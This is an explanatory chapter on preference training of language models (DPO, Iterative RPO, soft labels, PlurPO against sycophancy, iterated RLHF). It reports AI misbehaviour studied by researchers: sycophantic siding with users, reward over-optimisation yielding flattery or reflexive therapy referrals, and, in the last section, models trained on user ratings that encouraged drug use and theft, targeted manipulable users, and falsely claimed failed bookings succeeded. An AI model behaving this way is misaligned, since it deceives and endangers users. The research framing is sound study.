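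If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. The change is worthwhile only if the extra reward makes up for this penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. It might give a very high score to an answer that repeats in every sentence how hard this must be for the woman, because no rater saw such an answer and marked it down. Second, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied. Without it, the model might produce the same high-scoring reply every time.

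### Training on pairs with DPO

DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the RLHF objective, which is that the best possible model for a given reward satisfies this equation:

R(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a scaling term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. When the developer subtracts one reward from the other, it cancels. What remains is a reward gap, called the margin, made entirely of probabilities that the two language models can supply:

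m = β × [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

DPO loss = −ln σ(m)

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference and the rejected answer's is 3 lower. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

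With a small β, even a mild preference requires a large change in the model's probabilities. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a rater choosing the better answer 62% of the time, but the chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, so the ratio between them has grown 148-fold.

The size of each update also depends on the margin, so it is largest when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's writing to degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment, summarised and held a conversation at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

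The formula also helps explain why closely matched pairs are useful. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If both answers to the woman open with the same two sentences, those sentences add the same amount to each side and cancel, so training acts only on the text from the first difference on. In a pair of unrelated answers, nearly every word contributes to the margin, including words the raters didn't care about.

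### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so very different models can have the same loss. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 7, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474. But the model has become less likely to write the answer the rater preferred. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which could be better or could be ones no rater has seen.

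Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this happen when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on school mathematics problems. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell during training. They added a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely:

Iterative RPO loss = DPO loss − (α / |y⁺|) × ln π(y⁺|x)

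Here |y⁺| is the chosen answer's length in tokens, and α sets the weight of the new term. With α at 0, this is ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. With these settings, the chosen answers became more likely during training, and accuracy after one round was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same loss for personal advice.

In the running example, suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and an initial log-probability of −200:

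| | DPO term | Likelihood term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.693 |
| Chosen up 2, rejected down 3 | 0.474 | 0.990 | 1.464 |
| Chosen down 2, rejected down 7 | 0.474 | 1.010 | 1.484 |

The loss is now lower for the model that kept the chosen answer likely, though only by 0.02. The effect on each training step is small, but it continues after the margin is wide and the DPO term has almost stopped changing the model.

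*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that plain DPO can teach a model to tell a good answer from a bad one without teaching it to write the good one. Pang and colleagues also tried using the likelihood term alone, which amounts to SFT on the chosen answers, but the rejected answers became more likely along with the chosen ones. This would be a particular problem with the closely matched pairs described above, where the two answers share most of their words.

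The added term assumes that the chosen answer is worth imitating. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs whose chosen answers score 8 and rejected answers 6, making the chosen answers more likely could make the model worse. This is plausible because a weaker model than Llama 3 8B wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in the comparisons they took from UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization, lets the developer decide whether the chosen answer's probability should rise or fall while the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens.

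In ethical advice, the chosen answer may only be the less bad of the two. If both answers wrongly clear the woman of blame but one is more tactful about her colleague, raters will choose the tactful one, and the likelihood term will then train the model to clear her tactfully. Raters should therefore also say whether the chosen answer meets the written norm. If it doesn't, the developer can rewrite it or drop the pair.

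A wide margin doesn't prove that training went well either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods. Making the chosen answers more likely or widening the margin didn't reliably improve the models' answers to new prompts, as scored by a reward model, and very wide margins sometimes made them worse. Models that assigned the chosen answers a slightly lower likelihood often had more varied output and better results. Raising α therefore isn't automatically safer, and its value needs testing.

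### When raters disagree

So far, every pair has had a clear winner. Suppose instead that ten raters compare two answers to the woman and seven prefer the one that faults her. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these votes gives that answer a 70% chance of being preferred, which works out to a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Many developers would collapse the votes into a single label that says the answer faulting her won. The best gap then no longer exists, because a wider one always fits better:

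| Reward gap | Average loss over all ten votes | Loss with a single winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 1.218 | 0.018 |

If training uses all ten votes, the loss starts to rise once the gap passes 0.85, because the three dissenting votes count against a wider gap. If it uses only the majority's choice, the gap keeps widening until the developer stops training or the penalty for drifting holds it back. On contested moral questions, this teaches the model to be firmer than the raters were.

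Soft labels avoid this by recording the share of raters who preferred an answer, here 0.7. The simplest method keeps every vote as its own pair, with seven pairs ranking that answer higher and three ranking it lower. Conservative DPO does the same in one step by adding 0.7 times the loss for one ranking to 0.3 times the loss for the opposite ranking, so training aims for a gap of 0.85.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes an alternative that multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, where p is the share of raters who preferred the winning answer. For a 7–3 vote, the multiplier is 0.4. The methods differ in how they treat a divided pair:

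| Method | A 7–3 vote | A 5–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a single winner | Widens the gap without limit | Needs an arbitrary winner, then does the same |
| Conservative DPO | Aims for a gap of 0.85 | Aims for a gap of 0 |
| Geometric DPO | Widens the gap, but with less force | Ignores the pair |

In tests on summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and everyday planning, geometric DPO did better than conservative DPO, especially where most labels were only moderately confident. The labels came from an AI model, not human votes. According to the paper, conservative DPO fits the raters' split accurately, but reproducing a split is a different goal from writing the best answer. Geometric DPO therefore makes sense for norms where the developer believes there is a right verdict and treats dissent as noise, while conservative DPO is closer to what the developer wants when the split itself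 is the target.

Even then, a fitted gap of 0.85 doesn't mean that users will see a 70/30 split. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, state how far ideal DPO training would move the odds between two answers:

new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784. Suppose the two answers started out equally likely. The model would then almost never give the one that three in ten raters preferred. With β at 1, the multiplier is 7/3 and the model would give the two answers in the same 7-to-3 ratio as the raters, but it would also stay much closer to the reference on every other question. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal, so these are limits and not predictions.

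Soft labels still help, because contested pairs change the model much less than unanimous ones do. In RLHF, developers can also use a small gap between two rewards to find questions where the answer should acknowledge disagreement. But the labels only cover existing answers, so if neither answer tells the woman that reasonable people would judge her differently, the developer has to add one that does and have raters compare it with the others.

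A share based on few votes is also unreliable. If the public were evenly divided, ten randomly chosen raters would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Three raters would agree unanimously a quarter of the time, and the fitted gap would then be infinite. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns three out of three into four out of five.

Developers usually discard ties, which are pairs of answers of almost equal quality. Chen and colleagues note that the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2 kept only pairs with a clear difference. To see what ties do, Chen and colleagues trained models on translation and summarisation with and without them. Under ordinary DPO, adding ties lowered performance. It also kept the models closer to the reference model, which makes sense because an ideal model would leave the odds between tied answers unchanged.

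They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with older models that give ties their own probability. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model, answer A wins with probability σ(R(A) − R(B) − ln ν), where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training pushes the margin up on clear pairs and towards zero on tied ones. With this change, adding ties no longer hurt performance.

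There is more reason to keep ties in ethical advice than in translation. Discarding them removes many of the hard cases. The model then learns from conflicts in which one answer was obviously better and gets no direct training on how to handle close ones.

### How few examples it takes

*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) tests how many pairs DPO needs to change a model's moral leaning, using 12,000 short stories in English and French. Each story states a norm, a situation and what somebody wants, followed by an action that respects the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, Todd is with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents call. He either answers and promises to call back later, or ignores them.

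These actions served as the preference pairs. Nobody compared answers for this experiment, because the labels came with the stories. Crowdworkers had written the stories in English, and GPT-3.5 had translated them. The researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had only been pretrained, and set β to 0.1. They trained one version to prefer the moral action and another to prefer the immoral one. They tested both on about 3,500 held-out stories and averaged the results over five runs.

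Training on just 84 examples had a visible effect. With 840, the model almost always favoured moral actions, or almost always immoral ones, depending on the labels. It shifted somewhat more easily in English than in French. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 58.7% before training to between 58.1% and 59.2% afterwards, even when it had learned to favour immoral actions.

The training also treated every label as certain. In one story, Kent wants to make the yard where his children play more secure. Installing cameras is labelled moral, and installing an electric fence to keep intruders out is labelled immoral. When four French annotators checked a sample of the stories, they split evenly on 7.2% of the actions labelled immoral. Soft labels would have given less weight to the pairs containing those actions.

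Leteno and colleagues counted the model as favouring the moral action if the story had lower perplexity with that ending than with the other. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means that the model finds a text more predictable. DPO directly changes these probabilities, so the test shows that training carried over to new stories of the same kind, but it doesn't measure the quality of any advice.

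Measuring perplexity can give a very different result from asking a model to choose. For a version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions, the moral action had the lower perplexity in only 46% of the English stories, but when the researchers described the situation and asked the model to choose an action, it picked the moral one about 94% of the time. They didn't report this choice test for the models they had trained with DPO. Those models might assign a low probability to a story in which Todd ignores his parents and still tell a user who did the same that he had done nothing wrong.

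## A complete training run against siding with the user

Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO) is a training method that aims to stop a model from siding with whoever is asking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a full training run, from the first questions to the final tests. The training feedback came from the model's own simulation of the people its advice would affect, not from human raters. Human judgements guided the researchers' tuning beforehand and set most of the targets for the tests afterwards.

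The method assumes that models side with users partly because they don't consider the other people involved. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in their live chats. The chatbot that affirmed users raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving one. But the researchers had told it to affirm users, so siding with the user may have caused it to leave out the other person's perspective, rather than the reverse.

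### From a question to preference pairs

In the paper's example, a busy researcher asks whether it's all right to have AI write their conference reviews, the reports that help decide which papers a conference accepts. The main run trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A second, frozen copy of the model played the people affected. Each round worked like this:

1. The frozen copy lists people who have a stake in the answer. Here it proposed ten, including the researcher's advisor and parents, and then kept the three most relevant: the papers' authors, the area chair (who oversees the reviewing) and the researcher's partner. A short list costs less to simulate and makes it harder for one group to fill the panel.
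2. The model in training writes ten answers from three kinds of prompt. Some prompts contain only the question, and an answer might begin, "Sounds like you need to prioritize self-care." Others ask for a reply from one stakeholder's perspective, such as "Don't you owe it to your fellow researchers to read their work?" For the rest, the model first rewrites the question from another person's point of view.
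3. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays the three stakeholders and the user in turn, and each accepts or vetoes the answer.
4. Answers that all four accept become the chosen ones, and answers that anyone vetoes become the rejected ones. The researchers train on these pairs with the Iterative RPO loss described earlier.

The updated model then writes ten new answers to each question. Qwen went through three of these rounds, which the paper calls epochs.

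The simulated people react to an answer's stance, which limits what a model can learn from the pairs. An answer that objects to AI-written reviews because the researcher might get caught should do about as well as one that objects because the authors deserve a careful reading.

### Why one objection is enough

Suppose the panel consisted of the researcher, their partner, a parent and the papers' authors. The first three might all welcome the advice to rest. It would then win a vote 3–1, even though the authors are the ones who would get a careless review. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a veto to avoid this kind of majority rule. With a veto, the simulation also has to predict only what each person would find unacceptable, not how they would rank ten answers.

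The drawback is that a panel can veto every answer, which leaves nothing to train on. This happened with the simulated stakeholders when the researchers applied the same procedure to Llama 3.1 8B. A simulated user who dislikes criticism can cause a similar problem by vetoing the critical answers the method needs. For other models, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adjust the settings. Its instructions suggest removing the user from the panel if the user vetoes almost every critical answer.

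The panel doesn't seem to reject answers simply because they endorse the user. In a sample from the first round on general advice, at least one panel member vetoed 84.8% of the endorsing answers and 83.7% of the critical ones. By the third round, the figures were 74.8% and 67.8%. These averages can't show whether the panel vetoed the right answers, though.

Unlike training with the simulated panel, training on the model's own preferences didn't make it side with users less often. In one variant, the researchers had the model say which of two answers it preferred and kept the rest of the procedure the same. On general advice, the trained model endorsed users 88.9% of the time, slightly more than the 82.6% before training.

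### Tuning, and answers in the wrong voice

The researchers tuned the method on 2,000 general advice questions, which they then set aside. Their target was the rate at which people's answers endorsed the user, which was 52.7% of the answers that took an explicit stance. One of the settings was α, the weight on keeping chosen answers likely:

| α | Endorsement rate | Answers written as a stakeholder |
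|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

They set α to 0.5. With the same simulated feedback, other values would have produced models that endorsed users a third or four-fifths of the time. So PlurPO later matches people's endorsement rate on similar questions partly because of this tuning.

The last column counts answers in which the model speaks as somebody in the story. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the loss causes this. That would make sense, because a higher α makes the model imitate the chosen answers more closely, and the model wrote some of those from a stakeholder's perspective.

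The extra round of training in the assistant's voice, which used answers sorted by the frozen copy, lowered the share of answers in the wrong voice from 3.4% to 0.6% on general advice. On statements about harmful conduct, the share of answers written in the voice of somebody in the story fell from 26.7% to 4.9%.

### Results on four tests

The researchers tested PlurPO on four model families: Qwen, Phi-4, Llama and Granite. They trained a separate version of each model for each kind of question, using 1,000 questions, and tested it on 1,000 held-out ones from the same source. No single trained model produced all of these results:

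| Measure | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intent to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears AITA posters whom readers faulted | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both narrators in a flipped pair | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from people's endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

The paper describes the figures for harmful intent and general advice as averages over the four models, and the two AITA figures appear to be averages too. Every row shows a large improvement, but the trained models still found no fault with about a third of the posters whom readers had faulted.

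On general advice, the models differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Qwen began 33 points above people's endorsement rate and finished within a point of it. If the four models count equally in the average, the other three went from about 13 points away on average to about 10. Granite matched people's rate before training but not afterwards. The researchers had developed the method on Qwen with this kind of question, so its close match is the least surprising result.

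The harmful-intent result is much more even across models. Qwen's rate fell from 52.3% to 2.8%, and by the same calculation the average for the other three fell from about 28% to about 4%.

"Intent to cause harm" describes those statements only loosely. Cheng and colleagues extracted them as single sentences from a Reddit advice forum, and many describe something that has already happened. One person threw away a cake after an argument, and another gets a little drunk before seeing somebody. When two annotators checked a sample, one thought 97% of the statements mentioned actions that would be harmful to affirm, and the other thought 85% did. A target of zero may therefore be slightly too strict.

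Nearly 12% of the statements fall under self-harm, including one from someone who had told another person about their suicidal thoughts. The model clearly should not endorse self-harm, but the endorsement rate falls just as much whether it scolds someone for disclosing suicidal thoughts or responds with care and directs them to help. A developer should test these cases separately before using a model trained to criticise.

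### Prompts and human answers as alternatives

A prompt might do the same job at lower cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried five, and "Be critical." was surprisingly effective, raising the share of Qwen's answers to harmful statements that took an explicit stance from 15.7% to 51.1%, compared with 85.5% for PlurPO. None of the five matched PlurPO across all four tests. The five prompts also often led the model to ignore the person's situation, for example by criticising the grammar of the message.

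In a further test, the researchers asked Qwen to consider the people its user's behaviour might affect. They also tried an automatic prompt optimiser, which never found an instruction that worked better than the original. Showing the model five examples of people's answers made no meaningful difference.

They then trained a version of Qwen on pairs based on human answers. For each general advice question, an answer became the chosen one if its stance matched that of the person who had replied. For harmful statements, the chosen answer was always critical. The table gives Qwen's endorsement rates:

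| Method | General advice | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Prompt to consider those affected | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| Training on pairs from human answers | 89.4% | 8.4% |
| PlurPO | 48.9% | 2.8% |
| Target | 49.6% | 0% |

The model trained on human answers had learned its training pairs perfectly by the third round, but on new advice questions it endorsed users more often than before. Individual answers may be a poor guide because the people who wrote them were not experts, and someone else might have taken the opposite stance on the same question.

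This result doesn't show that simulated feedback is better than human feedback, because the two methods chose from different kinds of answers. PlurPO's candidates were written from several perspectives, while the comparison model's came from ordinary sampling, which produces few critical answers. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same ten answers and change only who judges them. The researchers also didn't report training on AITA readers' verdicts, which would be the most obvious alternative to compare on that test.

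### Training a model to be neutral

A developer who doesn't want a model to side with the user could train it to take no side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built such a model, DPO-Neutral, by having an AI judge label Qwen's answers and training Qwen to prefer the neutral ones. On harmful statements, DPO-Neutral took an explicit stance in only 0.6% of its answers, compared with 85.5% for PlurPO. On general advice, the figures were 7.8% and 28.2%. The researchers didn't test it on AITA posts, where the user asks for a verdict.

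In one test case, a user says they don't really love their girlfriend and cheated on her last weekend. The neutral model says it is sorry to hear what they are going through and that their feelings are valid. This comforts the user and ignores the girlfriend, though the model doesn't say that cheating was fine. The PlurPO model calls cheating "a betrayal of trust" and tells the user to speak honestly to her if they are unhappy.

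People often take neutral replies as approval, and they have more reason to do so when they expect a chatbot to be objective and tell them when they are at fault. Across the harmful statements, DPO-Neutral accepted users' framing and validated their emotions significantly more often than PlurPO did.

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of neutrality, because the judge's instructions count an answer as neutral if it addresses only the user's feelings. The model could satisfy that standard just by reassuring the user. People also find neutrality and implied approval hard to tell apart. Two annotators for Cheng and colleagues agreed only 49% of the time when those were both options, compared with 84% when the choice was between explicit endorsement and criticism. A model trained to set out the girlfriend's interests without giving a verdict might do better than DPO-Neutral.

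### Blaming people who did nothing wrong

PlurPO's main drawback is that it makes the model too critical. On AITA posts, the trained Qwen model blamed more people whom readers had judged not at fault than the untrained model did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it is still the best model overall because it has the highest macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on at-fault and not-at-fault posts.

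Equal weight may not suit a real chatbot. Suppose that training lowers the share of at-fault users whom the model clears from 75% to 34%, and raises the share of blameless users whom it faults from 10% to 35%. The second pair of figures is invented. Among 200 users, the number of wrong verdicts then depends on how many were at fault:

| Users at fault | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
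|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 85 | 69 |
| 60 of 200 | 59 | 69 |

The same training reduces errors in the first group and increases them in the second. A developer therefore needs some idea of how often the chatbot's users are in the wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Wrongly clearing a user can hurt someone who isn't in the conversation, while wrongly faulting a user can lead them to apologise to a person who mistreated them.

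On the flipped pairs, the trained Qwen model faulted both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its errors didn't lean towards criticism. But readers had cleared the original poster in these conflicts, so each time the model faulted both narrators, it blamed someone they considered blameless.

Work on prompts suggests that developers can avoid some of the side effects of reducing sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, compared a strictly factual prompt with one that was equally firm about holding a position but allowed proportionate warmth. The warmer prompt cut the sycophancy rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, from 27.4% to 8.2%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 24.9%. Across four models, it led them to withhold deserved validation in at most 2 of 110 samples. The factual prompt lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate by another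 17.5 points but raised its rate of withholding deserved validation by 40.9 points. Withholding validation is a different mistake from assigning blame, but both may increase most with the last reductions in sycophancy.

Training a model to distrust users causes a similar problem on factual questions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which the model had first given a wrong answer, and reports that simple scepticism training can make models reject correct information from users.

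### Simulated people and AI judges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that the simulated stakeholders may reflect stereotypes or cultural biases in the model. If the model simulates every mother-in-law as taking offence, it will veto good advice on behalf of a woman who wouldn't have minded. The researchers collected no new data from people, so they couldn't check whether real authors, partners or parents would have cast the same vetoes.

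The trained model's performance also depended on which model simulated the stakeholders. It did about as well with GPT-5.5 as with the frozen Qwen copy, but consistently did worst with DeepSeek-V4. The researchers hadn't adapted the prompts to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4, so the difference may reflect prompt design more than how well each model understands people.

An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, labelled the answers in the tests. The human target also depends on the judge. In the earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, people's answers to general advice questions endorsed the user 39.1% of the time. In PlurPO's evaluation, which used a different judge with longer instructions, the figure was 49.6% on a sample of the same collection. This difference of more than 10 points is larger than the 8.0-point gap left after training. PlurPO still performed best when the researchers used the original instructions,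 so the ranking of methods seems more reliable than the exact distance from human behaviour.

If an answer didn't engage with the user's situation, the judge discarded it and the researchers sampled again, up to five times. They did this for every method, but a real user would see the first answer.

That answer also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeatedly sampled PlurPO's answers to the same AITA post, two answers gave the same verdict 75.7% of the time, so about one time in four, someone who asked twice would be cleared once and faulted once. On harmful statements, two answers agreed 96.7% of the time.

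### Reusing the data for a larger model

PlurPO needs a lot of computation. With ten answers, four simulated people, 1,000 questions and three rounds, a run involves up to 120,000 decisions to accept or veto an answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore reused the pairs they had built for Qwen3-8B to train Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Trained this way, the larger model was less sycophantic on all four tests than with any of the alternatives they tried. This is encouraging because the pairs contained answers written by the smaller model, which the larger one might never have produced.

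Reused pairs can also pass on unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a teacher's excessive agreement from preference data that looks neutral. PlurPO's pairs discourage siding with the user, but they could also pass on the smaller model's stereotypes about stakeholders or its readiness to find fault. A developer who reuses them should measure wrongful blame again in the larger model, because the smaller model's results can't rule it out there.

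## Repeating the cycle and knowing when to stop

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he wronged his best friend by missing her wedding for a work trip and telling her only two days before. The finetuned model says he did nothing wrong in most of its answers, but raters prefer the few that say he let her down. After training on their comparisons, the model says so almost every time. Its answers now differ in other ways. One suggests that he apologise without listing excuses, and another calls him a selfish friend who deserves to lose her. The old comparisons are little help in choosing between these two, because the raters rarely saw a pair in which both answers faulted him.

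In RLHF, the reward model also becomes outdated. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, explains that the reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly earn low rewards, so its scores can become unreliable for the higher-scoring answers that come later. In DPO, training on old pairs mostly lowers the probability of answers that the model has already stopped writing.

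### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the developer sets aside two groups of questions that never enter training. One is for checks after every round. The other stays unopened until the end, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the scores improve is partly fitting the questions behind those scores. A round then goes like this:

1. Sample several answers to each training question from the current model. Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so it helps to add some from earlier versions.
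2. Select the pairs to rate. Good candidates are pairs where the reward model gives each answer about a 50% chance of winning, where two reward models trained on different data disagree, or where the model's own answers reach opposite verdicts. Fill part of the batch, perhaps three pairs in ten, at random.
3. Have raters compare the pairs under the current rating guide, without telling them which version of the model wrote which answer. Let them mark both answers as bad.
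4. Train on the new comparisons mixed with the old ones.
5. Run the first group of fixed questions, with the same instructions and the same judge as in the baseline measurement.
6. Read the pairs on which raters disagreed, and revise the guide where it was silent or ambiguous.

The random share in step 2 catches mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes one that Anthropic's researchers found while training an early assistant. The reward model scored an expert-sounding answer about US presidential elections, which contained subtle errors, much higher than one in which the assistant admitted not knowing. A rule that sends only uncertain pairs to raters would have skipped this pair.

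*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and found that most comparison tasks don't let raters say that both answers are bad.

Revising the guide also makes some old labels wrong. To estimate how many, the developer can have raters judge a sample of old pairs again under the new version. If they change 30 of 200 labels, about 1,500 labels in a collection of 10,000 probably contradict the new guide. Mixing them with new labels unchecked would train the model on both versions.

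### From revised examples to fresh comparisons

Early projects repeated the cycle by adding examples for the model to imitate. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) did this with GPT-3 at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose sensitive topics, wrote down a position on each, and finetuned the model on just 80 questions with carefully written answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as housing and technology. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly at first.

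Three people then rated each of the model's answers to other questions from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. Solaiman and Dennison used results on a validation set to find weaknesses, revised the 80 examples once, and reported scores on a separate test set. The finetuned models scored higher than both the original models and control models finetuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and the ratings improved with model size. The researchers used the ratings to decide what to add, but they trained the model only on written answers, so this was supervised finetuning and not preference training.

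Delphi, the model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, received more than four million queries from the public through its online demo. According to Jiang and colleagues, these exposed biases as well as surprisingly good judgements. The developers collected more annotations on queries from the demo and trained an improved version, Delphi+, which also learned by imitating people's judgements. The queries were valuable because they showed what people ask when researchers don't write the questions, although visitors trying to trip up the model probably ask odder things than people who want advice.

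Bai and colleagues trained the best model they could with RLHF, asked crowdworkers which of its answers they preferred, added those comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and language model. They repeated this cycle, and ran several versions side by side to keep the answers varied. Their penalty for drifting from the starting model was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary, so they depended heavily on the fresh comparisons to keep the reward model reliable.

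A newer model could look better just because it had more data or better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the early data, while the other was an even mixture of early comparisons, comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons from the refreshed models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons improve a model more than extra old ones do, but the experiment covered only helpfulness.

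The comparisons also became harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the early data and 67% on answers from the refreshed models. Once every answer to the man is reasonably fair, the remaining differences are subtler, so later comparisons probably need more careful raters.

### Rising rewards and falling approval

A reward model estimates, with some error, what raters would think of an answer. Training can raise the model's scores either by improving the answers or by finding answers that the model overrates. The easy improvements tend to run out, so more and more of the later gains in score come from the model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

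In the invented table below, a developer compares each round's model with the finetuned model it started from. The reward column shows how much higher that round's reward model scores the new model's answers. The next column uses the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model to convert this gap into a predicted chance of winning a comparison. The last column shows how often independent raters, whose judgements never enter training, actually prefer the new model.

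| Round | Reward gain | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 66% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% | 74% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 92% | 65% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 94% | 56% |

A developer who sees only the reward would release the model from round 5, which raters barely prefer to the starting point. Comparing predicted wins with actual wins would reveal the problem before approval clearly drops. The gap between them grows from 9 points in round 2 to 16 in round 3, although raters like the two models about equally.

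Independent raters cost money, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the language model and the other to test it. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the test model's scores were lower. This check can miss errors that both reward models share, such as rewarding flattery because raters in both halves liked it.

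An early version of Anthropic's assistant shows what over-optimised advice can look like. Many of the trained models urged users to seek therapy or professional help whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected their data on harmful requests. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model could learn from the comparisons what to avoid but not what an excellent answer looks like. A bland, safe reply was enough for a very high score. The model had reached the extreme upper end of the scores in the reward model's data on harmlessness but still had room to improve on helpfulness, a difference that a single average reward would have hidden.

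The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of questions where helpfulness mattered. They also planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead of the worst.

Repeating the cycle reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people's true preferences, so the researchers could measure over-optimisation exactly. It decreased with each round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting every round from the original model was the most robust option, though it left less flexibility for optimisation. A likely reason for the robustness is that a model that continues from the previous round keeps any faults it learned there.

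### When users supply the reward

Fresh feedback doesn't help if its source rewards the wrong thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by training Llama 3 8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, the form in which developers usually receive user ratings.

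The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something like drugs, violence or theft, and approved of answers that encouraged them. In the second, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions, and in the fourth, they wanted to book a trip with a tool that failed without their seeing it. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, agreeing with extreme political views, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

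It seems unrealistic that every user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from the background they gave and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

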